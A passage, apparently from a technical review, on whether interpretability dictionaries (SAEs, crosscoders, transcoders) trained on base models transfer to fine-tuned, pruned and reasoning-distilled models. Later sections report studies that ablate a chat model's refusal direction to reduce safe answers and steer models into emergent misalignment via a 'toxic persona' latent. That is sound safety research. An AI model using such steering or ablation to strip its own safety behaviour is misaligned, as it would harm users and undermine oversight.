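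An SAE that reconstructs badly might still contain some latents that work. To check, the researchers took about 1,000 ordinary latents from each SAE and correlated each latent's strength on the base model with its strength on the fine-tuned model, token by token. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma latents had correlations above 0.8, so a few may have kept responding to the same things, though the researchers warned that this could be noise.

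They also compared each latent's effect on the model's output and got similarities of 0.9996 for Mistral and 0.952 for Gemma. At first they took the high score for Gemma as evidence that the latents that still fired in the same way also had similar effects. They soon added a correction. If d is a latent's decoder direction and W_U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into scores for each possible next token, the test compared

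W_U d (base model) with W_U′ d (tuned model)

Both sides of the comparison use the same direction d because they come from the same SAE. A high similarity therefore shows only that fine-tuning barely changed W_U. If the fine-tuned model represents the feature in another direction, the test can't detect this.

The experiment also didn't include native SAEs for the tuned models, so the change from 0.15 to 0.16 doesn't show how much better a native SAE would have been. It tested the SAEs on their training text, but people mostly use the tuned models for mathematics and code, where they may differ more from the base models.

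### Newer models

Base SAEs worked on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2, although they had failed on that of the original Gemma. Lieberum and colleagues trained native SAEs at three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model and compared them with base SAEs on 1,024 answers written by that model. Both sets added little loss, with the base SAEs adding slightly more. The gap in unexplained variance was larger, as it had been for Mistral.

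Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly and how often the model uses features it already had, which a base SAE can still reconstruct. Fine-tuning would also add some chat-specific features that the base SAE misses. If these features have little influence on the next token, missing them would lower explained variance without adding much loss. This explanation fits the results. Lieberum and colleagues also trained their native SAEs on web documents wrapped in chat formatting, so SAEs trained on real conversations might have beaten the base SAEs by more.

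Inserting an SAE trained on the base model into the instruction-tuned model sometimes reduced the loss on user prompts. Lieberum and colleagues explain that instruction tuning teaches a model to write answers, not to predict what users will type, so its loss on prompts isn't meaningful. Researchers should therefore measure added loss only on the model's answers.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, tested a Gemma Scope SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 409,000 tokens of web text. The SAE added 0.863 to the loss of the base model and 0.886 to that of the chat model. By this measure, it worked almost as well on the chat model as on the base model, but it was not very accurate on either. An increase of 0.863 in the loss means that the model gives the correct token 58% less probability.

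Farrell and colleagues then used base SAEs to make the chat model fail multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Whenever one of ten selected latents fired, they set its strength to a large negative number. The method worked much less well when they kept the same triggers but pushed the activations in random directions, so at least for these latents, the base SAE's directions still had specific effects in the chat model.

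Llama Scope (He et al.) tested SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the instruction-tuned version, using about 4,000 real chats. Added loss and L0 did not rise significantly at any layer except the last. One middle-layer SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss and only 0.090 to the tuned model's. The paper points out that this doesn't show the SAE is better suited to the tuned model, because predictions on chats may be less sensitive to errors in the activations. The test changed both the model and the text, and it included no SAEs trained on the tuned model for comparison, so it can rule out a severe decline but not a moderate one.

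### The last layer

An experiment with native SAEs in *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found a failure in the deepest layer. It used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from a text full of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the base model and on the instruction-tuned model with identical settings, at six layers. They inserted both kinds into the tuned model and compared them at the same L0.

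The base SAE and the native SAE had nearly the same effect at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest layer Wang and colleagues tested, the base SAE added more loss than the native one. The difference was much larger on the tuned model's own answers to instructions. They conclude that the base SAE misses directions in this layer that the tuned model needs to follow instructions.

The agreement in the early layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Inserting an SAE into an early layer of Dream can lower the loss, so added loss is a questionable measure of accuracy there. Wang and colleagues also report explained variance, but like He and colleagues, they divide the error by the activations' mean squared length instead of their variance. This raises the score of any SAE that reproduces the average activation, and it shrinks the differences between scores. If the average accounts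 for 80% of the squared length, an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0.80, and scores of 0.92 and 0.94 would correspond to 0.60 and 0.70 under the usual formula.

There are good reasons to expect a base model's sparse autoencoders to work worse near the end of a fine-tuned network. Each layer with changed weights can add to the difference between the two models, so the difference tends to grow with depth. The residual stream after the last layer is also used only to choose the next token, and instruction tuning is meant to change that choice. But gradual growth alone would not explain why He and colleagues found a problem only at layer 31 of Llama, counting from zero. For Dream, the decline could start anywhere between layers 23 and 27, since Wang and colleagues tested none of the layers in between.

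### Pruned models

Pruning also changes a model's weights, by setting some of them to zero to save memory and computation. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. A method called Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied Google's SAEs for two Gemma models to pruned versions of those models. It also measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

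| Model | Weights removed | Unexplained variance | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 26.7% | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, Wanda | 28.3% | 93.1 | 489 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30%, magnitude | 36.9% | 52.9 | 2,359 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, Wanda | 37.3% | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50%, magnitude | 53.3% | 57.9 | 303,290 |
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 1.1% | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, Wanda | 1.6% | 10.4 | 822 |
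| Gemma 3 1B | 30%, magnitude | 2.4% | 10.0 | 333 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, Wanda | 2.4% | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50%, magnitude | 7.7% | 4.5 | over 1 million |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned with Wanda, at least at moderate levels. The result for Gemma 2 with 30% of its weights removed supports this. But with 50% of Gemma 3's weights removed, the model is useless, with a perplexity of 34,020, even though the SAE still explains 97.6% of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the model still works, or that the latents still play the same part in its computation.

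Pruned activations may also be easier to reconstruct. When Borobia and colleagues trained new SAEs on Gemma 3, the SAEs left 36.7% of the variance unexplained on the full model, but only 24.1% on a version with 60% of its weights removed by Wanda. An SAE trained on the full model could therefore score well on the pruned model and still be much worse than one trained on the pruned model itself.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half of Gemma 2 2B's weights with Wanda, trained new SAEs at layer 12 of the pruned model, and compared them with the original SAEs. On the residual stream, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. But the original SAE added less loss (0.109 compared with 0.172), so the two measures again give opposite rankings.

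The original SAEs did worse at other hook points. They explained 80% of the variance in attention outputs, compared with 86% for the new SAEs, and 63% of the variance in MLP outputs, compared with 75%. One reason may be that an MLP output comes entirely from one layer whose weights have changed, while the residual stream also contains the token's starting vector. Most of the tests on chat models used only the residual stream, so their good results may not hold for MLP or attention outputs.

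### Do the newest suites include SAEs for tuned models?

Google now trains separate SAEs for tuned models. According to McDougall and colleagues, Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs and transcoders for every layer of both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, at all five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The first Gemma Scope had SAEs trained on only one tuned model, at three of its layers. Users of Gemma 3's official chat models therefore no longer need to use SAEs trained on the base models, but anyone who fine-tunes Gemma 3 further still needs to know whether the existing SAEs work on the new model.

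Qwen-Scope, the official SAE suite for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, mostly relies on base-model SAEs transferring to the fine-tuned versions. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals* lists SAEs for seven models, all of them base models except the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-27B. A separate paper, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, presents SAEs trained directly on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. For the 1.7B and 8B models, researchers can therefore compare SAEs trained on the base model with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version without training any themselves, although differences in how the two suites were trained would complicate the comparison.

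### What predicts success

The size of the weight change is the most obvious predictor of whether an SAE will work on a fine-tuned model, but changes of the same size can have very different effects. The only complete failures in the middle layers came from versions of the original Gemma 2B, whose instruction-tuned weights had moved unusually far from the base weights. In pruning experiments, however, the smaller change was not the better one for the SAEs. For a given number of removed weights, magnitude pruning makes the smallest possible change, measured by the sum of squares, because it removes the smallest weights. Wanda changes the weights by at least as much, yet the SAEs reconstructed the activations of Wanda-pruned models better in every comparison, because Wanda also uses the model's inputs to choose which weights to remove.

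Comparing activations therefore makes more sense. The cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.67 correctly predicted which SAE would work, and measuring them takes only a small sample of text and no new SAE. However, two models are too few to set a cutoff, so a similarity of 0.85 may not be safe. The published tests described here also cover only models with up to 9 billion parameters. Heavier fine-tuning, such as long reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, could move activations further than the chat tuning used in most of these tests.

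SAEs on the residual stream in early and middle layers have mostly transferred well, but those on the last layer failed to transfer in both Llama and Dream. A researcher who can choose the layer should avoid the end of the network or use a native SAE there.

Outlier tokens need a separate check, because an average over all tokens can hide them, and so can cosine similarity. In both the mathematics and the Python model, the activation on the first token of a passage had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the base model's, higher than on later tokens. But the first token is often an outlier with a very long activation vector, and even a small difference in that vector's angle or length can switch on thousands of latents.

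## Do the features keep their meaning, and what does the old dictionary miss?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a fine-tuned model's activations perfectly even when the labels on its latents are wrong. Suppose that in the base model, latent 1's direction represents jokes and latent 2's represents anger, and fine-tuning swaps their meanings. Every activation is still a sum of the same two directions, so the reconstruction is as good as before, but anyone who relies on the old labels will mistake angry messages for jokes.

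Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show that the same problem arises with any rotation inside the space that the latents span. They use a simplified linear autoencoder, which reconstructs x as WWᵀx, where the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. Rotating these directions among themselves gives W′ = WQ, where QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so

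W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The reconstruction is identical for every x, but information that was in one latent may now be spread over many. In a real SAE, sparsity rules out many such rotations because they would make more latents active, but it doesn't rule out a swap, which leaves the number of active latents unchanged.

Gupte and colleagues also observed something like this in practice. They trained Pythia 160M for five generations, each on text written by the previous one, and trained a control model on the same amount of real text. Fine-tuning the original SAE on each model closed most of the gap in reconstruction between them. A probe on all the latents recovered too. Probes limited to the best one, two or five latents still did worse on the model trained on generated text, so the information was there but less concentrated. On Gemma 2 2B, the results varied between layers and measures.

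A latent's label can fail at the SAE's encoder, if the latent fires on different text than before, or at its decoder, if later layers respond differently to the latent's direction. Each needs its own test, because a label can pass one and fail the other. To test the encoder, researchers run both models on the same text and compare the examples that activate the latent most strongly. To test the decoder, they usually use steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model generates text and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts.

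### Where a new concept ends up

A dictionary trained before fine-tuning has no latent for a concept that the model learned during fine-tuning. Suppose the new concept's direction has a cosine of 0.3 with each of four mutually perpendicular old latents and is perpendicular to all the rest. Each of the four has a threshold of 3 and no bias. On a token where the concept has strength 5, each of the four gets an input of 1.5 and stays off, so the whole concept ends up in the reconstruction error. On a token where it has strength 12, each gets 3.6 and fires, so the concept looks like four unrelated old ones. Together the four latents capture 4 × 0.3² = 36% of the concept's squared length, and the other 64% stays in the error.

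Explained variance barely falls when the dictionary misses a rare concept. For example, if the concept appears on one token in 1,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variance there, missing it completely lowers explained variance by about 0.01 percentage points.

### Does fine-tuning mostly reuse old features?

Lieberum and colleagues argued that base SAEs work on chat models because fine-tuning mostly reweights old features. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Their TopK SAEs had 65,536 latents, with 100 active per token.

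The simplest alternative explanation is that base SAEs transfer because chat tuning barely changes the activations. To exclude it, Galichin and colleagues ran both models of each pair on the same web text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

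averaging the top and the bottom over tokens. The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. They also divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. This gave 0.1 to 0.5, which means that 18 to 67 of the 100 active latents were the same.

The results fit the hypothesis, but they also fit other explanations. Small changes in the activation can move latents near the cutoff into or out of the top 100, so there would be some turnover even if no feature had changed its role. If a new concept were spread over old latents, as in the example above, the SAE could still reconstruct much of it, using different latents than before.

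Galichin and colleagues' second test concerned refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They chose the latents whose strength rose most from harmless to harmful instructions, and combined those latents' directions to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. They did this with latents chosen on the chat model, and again with latents chosen on the base model. Only 5 of the 64 latents were in both sets.

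| Latents chosen on | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers after removing the combination | Harmless prompts refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

Without intervention, nearly all the chat model's answers to harmful requests were safe. Removing the chat combination reduced the share of safe answers as much as removing the true refusal direction did, so directions from the old dictionary can control a behavior that chat tuning is supposed to instill.

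Whether the old latents had changed roles is less clear. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 latents captured only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The chat combination also matched the refusal direction better than the base combination did, which alone could explain its larger effect. Comparing combinations with equal cosines would be fairer. Galichin and colleagues also took activations from the chat model at the last token of its chat template, but from the base model, which has no template, at a line break, so some of the 59 latents that differed may simply respond to formatting.

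### How a latent comes to look chat-only

A frozen base SAE can only describe activations in terms of old features, so finding new ones takes a dictionary that has seen both models. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. For each token, it reads both models' activations at the same layer and computes a single strength f_j for each latent. Each latent has two directions, one per model:

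x̂_base = Σ f_j d_j,base + b_base

x̂_chat = Σ f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base direction is useless, so training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore look for new concepts by comparing the lengths of each latent's base and chat directions. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version.

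The original crosscoder used an L1 penalty, which adds f_j(‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖) to the loss for each latent. Minder and colleagues show two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look chat-only.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat activation and 0.4 to the base activation. With f_j = 1, a squared-error loss and a penalty weight of 1, the best length n for the chat direction minimizes (2 − n)² + n, so n = 1.5. For the base direction, (0.4 − n)² + n is smallest at n = 0. The latent therefore counts as chat-only even though the base model also has the concept, and the missing 0.4 goes into the base model's reconstruction error.

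The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. A shared latent with strength f and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. The two separate latents have the same total penalty, f(0 + 1) + f(1 + 0) = 2f. Splitting even saves a latent if the models use the concept on partly different text. Describing that properly takes three latents, one for the shared uses and one for each model's own, but the split version needs only two.

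BatchTopK crosscoders limit the number of active latents and don't penalize the lengths of directions. This removes the pressure that causes shrinkage, and it makes splitting expensive, because two active latents use up more of the limit than one. The change had a large effect on the counts (latents between the categories are left out):

| Category | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
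| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

To identify the artifacts, Minder and colleagues checked whether each chat-only latent's contribution was also present in the base model. They found the factor β by which to multiply the contribution to best fit the base model's reconstruction error, did the same for the chat model's error, and divided the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base error contains none of the latent's contribution, and a high ratio indicates shrinkage. The same calculation on the reconstructions detects decoupling. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed these tests, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed. The two crosscoders differed in the same way on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B.

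Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the relatively longest chat directions, and more of them passed than in the L1 set at every cutoff they tried. We therefore can't conclude that all but 134 of the 3,176 L1 latents were artifacts. BatchTopK also favors shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone, so the crosscoder may miss some new concepts.

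### What remained after removing the artifacts

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents were easy to interpret. Some fired on requests for harmful instructions, others on false claims by the user, missing information or the requested length of the answer. Steering with the harmful-request latent made the chat model say it could not give instructions for making cheese at home, although it then offered some general information. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

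Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents matter for the chat model's behavior. They added the chosen latents' contributions to the base model's activation and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the relatively longest chat directions closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens measured in each answer, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, this ranking did not identify the latents that mattered.

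Even the crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models, missed much of what distinguishes the chat model. Using all of its latents closed 78% of the gap on those early tokens but only 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, replacing only the base model's reconstruction error (the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to describe) with the chat model's closed slightly more of the gap than replacing the reconstruction.

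The remaining chat-only latents aren't necessarily new concepts, either. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat tuning from an old one that the chat model uses on different text. In the L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction (a cosine above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts. This is probably the most direct evidence for reuse. For these latents, a label based on the base model's text would be wrong for the chat model even though the direction had stayed the same.

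Crosscoders have the opposite problem with narrow fine-tuning, such as teaching a model one false fact. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue that such changes are too rare and small to displace other features from the active latents. Their version reserves most of the dictionary for differences between the models, an approach also used in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), and adds a loss term for predicting x_tuned − x_base. It found latents that controlled the trained behavior in all ten models they tested, while the best standard crosscoder variant did so in six.

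Kassem and colleagues checked whether their method finds differences where there are none by running it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means that the latent's directions in the two models are equally long. This check is useful but easy to pass, because identical models do not differ at all on the same text. Two models fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test.

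### How many latents match when nothing has changed?

Two SAEs trained on the same model can differ a great deal, so if an SAE trained on the base model and one trained on the chat model share few latents, differences between the models may not be the reason. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. With 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, the two SAEs shared only about 30%.

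Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Across nine such SAEs, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable.

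Suppose two base SAEs with different seeds share 38% of their latents, while a base SAE and a chat SAE share 35%. Fine-tuning then accounts for only 3 points of the missing overlap. Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, rose with longer training, and was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline with their own settings rather than reuse the 30% from Llama.

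A shared starting point can also inflate the overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, and they suspect that this explains another group's success in matching latents between layers. McDougall and colleagues started the chat SAE from the finished base SAE, so some latents may match only because training never changed them. The fair comparison is a second SAE that starts from the same base SAE and trains for just as long on the base model.

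### A frozen SAE as a measuring instrument

Running one frozen SAE on both models avoids the problem of seeds. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) did this with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B and an SAE trained for it. Chopra fine-tuned the model separately on logical inference, mathematics, safety and tool use, then compared activations and latents before and after on the same test examples. After 2,000 examples of logical inference, the activations at layer 22 had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the vectors of latent strengths had a cosine similarity of only 0.557.

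Chopra argues that since the SAE is frozen, any change in the latents "reflects a genuine representational shift". The latents can change only if the activations do, but a large change in the latents doesn't require a large change in what the model represents. Suppose an SAE has 20 perpendicular latents, all with a threshold of 3 and no bias. In the original model, ten have an input of 3.1 and ten have 2.9, so ten are on. Fine-tuning lowers five of the first group to 2.9 and raises five of the second to 3.1. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models is then 0.999 for the activations but only 0.5 for the latents.

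The high cosine between the raw activations can be misleading too. If every activation is the sum of the same constant vector of length 10 and a token-dependent part of length 2, fine-tuning could replace the token-dependent part with something perpendicular to it and the cosine would still be 100/104, or 0.96. So the contrast between 0.960 and 0.557 could come from an oversensitive SAE, an insensitive cosine or both. Subtracting the average activation before computing the raw cosine would help make the cosine more sensitive.

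Several controls would help interpret the drop in the latents' cosine. One could add random vectors to the original activations, scaled so that the cosine between the original and perturbed activations is 0.960, and run the SAE on the perturbed ones. If the latents' cosine again fell to about 0.56, the drop would be little evidence of which features had changed. One could also fine-tune the same model for equally long on neutral text, as Gupte and colleagues did with their control models, to see how much any training changes the latents. Comparing the frozen SAE with one adapted to the new model would show what the old dictionary misses. Steering would still be needed to test whether the latents do what their labels suggest.

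Chopra's conclusion that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mostly affects early layers depends on how the paper counts latents. It reports that 30 latents switched on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists the ten most affected latents for each unusually disruptive direction of change, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The latents' cosine after safety training was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so by this measure the later layer changed more, as it did in the other tasks.

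### Testing the latents by steering

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also used a frozen SAE but tested its findings further. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The OpenAI team applied its base-model SAE to GPT-4o before and after such fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behavior. They ranked the latents by how much their average activation had increased and steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making the answers incoherent.

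The strongest latent, "toxic persona", responds most to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The direction therefore still had the expected effect after fine-tuning, which comparing latent strengths cannot establish.

The team had also trained models on correct answers in the same subjects, which controlled for the effects of fine-tuning in general. The change in the toxic persona latent separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. The latent's activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, although misaligned answers did not appear until the share was at least 25%. It did not rise much in models fine-tuned on human-written data, even though some of these models gave answers that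 were both incoherent and misaligned, so the latent was not just responding to any kind of damage.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar latents in four open models. Steering with a single latent made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. In misaligned models, it returned the rates of misaligned answers nearly to their original levels.

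These experiments are strong evidence that fine-tuning can amplify features the model already had. They can't rule out that it also adds new ones, because a search through the old dictionary can only find features in that dictionary. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also studied only brief fine-tuning with a known and obvious effect, and it suggests that longer training might require crosscoders.

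Steering the original model with a direction found in the tuned one is weaker evidence of reuse, because the two models' later layers are probably so similar that the original would respond to the direction even if it never used it. Kassem and colleagues used this method to make an original model endorse a false baking tip, and they interpret similar results for misalignment as a sign that the capability was already there. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids the problem by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares their effects with those of the same number of random directions.

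## Do transcoders still describe a model after fine-tuning?

A transcoder trained on a base model can misdescribe a fine-tuned version even if the activations it reads haven't changed, because it still approximates the base model's MLP. An SAE fails only if the activations change. In one reasoning model, researchers found that most of what fine-tuning added depends on the new MLPs.

### Two sources of error

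Write MLP for the base model's MLP, MLP′ for the tuned model's, TC for a transcoder trained on the base model, and x′ for the input that the MLP receives in the tuned model. The transcoder's error is then

MLP′(x′) − TC(x′) = [MLP(x′) − TC(x′)] + [MLP′(x′) − MLP(x′)]

The first bracket is the transcoder's own error on the new inputs. Like an SAE's error, it grows if fine-tuning moves the inputs away from the training data. It isn't small even on the base model, where Lieberum and colleagues found that, at the same L0, their transcoders added more loss than SAEs on the MLP output.

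The second bracket is the difference between the two MLPs on the same inputs. The transcoder doesn't appear in it, so making the transcoder imitate the old MLP more accurately can't reduce it.

Suppose that on some token the base model's MLP outputs (4, 0) and the transcoder predicts (3.5, 0). The fine-tuned MLP receives the same input but outputs (4, 3). The error grows from (0.5, 0) to (0.5, 3), so its squared length rises from 0.25 to 9.25, and the whole increase comes from the change in the MLP. Because the transcoder reads only the MLP's input, the same latents fire with the same strengths as before, and L0 looks normal. An SAE on the MLP's output would receive (4, 3) and could represent the added 3 if one of its latents pointed that way.

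The two parts can also cancel. If the tuned MLP had output (3.5, 0), the total error would have been zero. It therefore makes sense to measure them separately, and the second part doesn't even require a transcoder. One runs the tuned model, passes each MLP's input through both the old and the new MLP, and compares the outputs. If fine-tuning changed only the attention weights, the difference is zero. (For transcoders trained with the normalization gain folded into the MLP, a change in the gain counts as a change in the MLP.)

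Training a transcoder on more varied text helps it handle a fine-tuned model's inputs, but doesn't account for changes to the model's MLPs. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained cross-layer transcoders on a mixture of pretraining text, reasoning transcripts and instruction data, but ran all of it through the base version of Qwen3 8B. Their transcoders may cope well with the inputs that a chat version produces, but they have still learned the base model's MLPs. A change to one MLP also affects more of a cross-layer transcoder, because each latent contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. If fine-tuning changes the MLP in layer 20, the contributions to that layer from latents in all earlier layers may be wrong.

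### What a circuit graph would show

Circuit tracing replaces a model's MLPs with transcoders. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) draws an attribution graph for a prompt. The nodes are the input tokens, the active latents and the most likely next tokens, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. The graph also has error nodes for the part of the MLPs' output that the transcoders don't reproduce. When base transcoders are used on a tuned model, these nodes include both parts of the error.

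Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give the effect of an earlier latent on a later one as

a · (d · J · e)

where a is the earlier latent's strength, d its decoder direction and e the later latent's encoder direction. J describes how the layers in between pass the signal on, with attention patterns and normalization held fixed at their values for this prompt. If the transcoders come from the base model, a and J are the tuned model's but d and e are the base model's. The graph is a mixture of the two.

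Golimblevskaia and colleagues also use the product d·e alone to help label latents from the weights. With borrowed transcoders, this product is the same for every fine-tuned version of a model, so it provides no information about the fine-tuning.

A mixed graph can go wrong in two ways. First, suppose the tuned MLP in layer 15 has learned to raise the score of the word "Wait" by 3, and no latent in the base transcoder does this. The graph assigns that increase to an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph shows that something in layer 15 favored "Wait" but not what caused it.

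Suppose the base MLP raised the score of "Paris" by 4 and fine-tuning removed this effect. The base transcoder's latent still fires and contributes +4, and the unreadable error node cancels it by contributing −4. The total is right, but the graph contains a readable path to "Paris" that no longer exists in the tuned model, so someone who inspects only the labelled latents will describe the base model instead.

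Hanna and colleagues warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms if much of its flow starts at error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that traces back to the prompt through latents alone. The completeness score is the share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance. On the base model, their best transcoders scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness over 100 prompts. Even with native transcoders, 38% of the influence started at error nodes, so a large error share on a tuned model doesn't by itself indicate a mismatch.

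The scores can also be too high for borrowed transcoders because they use absolute values. In the "Paris" example, the +4 and the −4 count equally, so half of the direct influence on "Paris" counts as explained, even though the tuned model no longer performs the computation behind that half.

Error nodes restore the tuned model's output. Without them, the prompt passes through the tuned model's attention and transcoders that imitate the base model's MLPs.

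### A reasoning model with its old MLPs

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) built almost exactly this combination, but used the real base MLPs instead of imitations. Their base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and their tuned model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 samples from its larger reasoning model, R1. The tuned model writes long chains of reasoning before answering and often interrupts itself with words like "Wait".

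Their hybrid model is the reasoning model with its MLPs replaced by the base model's in all 28 layers. A perfect base transcoder would match the base MLP's output on every input, so the hybrid behaves as the reasoning model would with perfect base transcoders in every layer and no error nodes. The first part of the error is therefore zero, and all of the hybrid's error comes from the second part.

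Hu and colleagues took 5 million tokens written by the reasoning model and counted how often another model's likeliest next token differed from the reasoning model's. They also let most of the models answer questions from four mathematics and science benchmarks, cutting off answers that fell into repetition:

| Model | Next-token error | Answers cut off for repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% | not given |
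| Hybrid | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Base MLPs plus adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Base MLPs plus adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs retrained | 8.5% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning model | 0% | 0.2% |

Even the base model agrees with the reasoning model on 61% of tokens, because many tokens are easy to predict. The hybrid shares all the reasoning model's weights outside the MLPs, but this removes only about a quarter of the base model's disagreements with the reasoning model. Ranking the models by KL divergence from the reasoning model gives the same order.

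The difference is clearer in the models' answers. The hybrid wrote about 1,200 tokens per answer on average, while the reasoning model wrote from about 4,000 on the easier mathematics benchmark to about 13,000 on problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The hybrid solved 5% of the AIME problems and almost never wrote "Wait". Some of its answers are short only because Hu and colleagues cut them off where the text began to repeat, as they did with 44% of its AIME answers.

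The hybrid may fail because its parts don't fit together, since the new attention weights developed alongside the new MLPs. Hu and colleagues tried to rule out the simplest version of this explanation by refitting the normalization gains on a million tokens, which left the average accuracy at about 30%. The hybrid did worse with worked examples in the prompt. A deeper mismatch is still possible, but it would also affect anyone who uses base transcoders in every layer.

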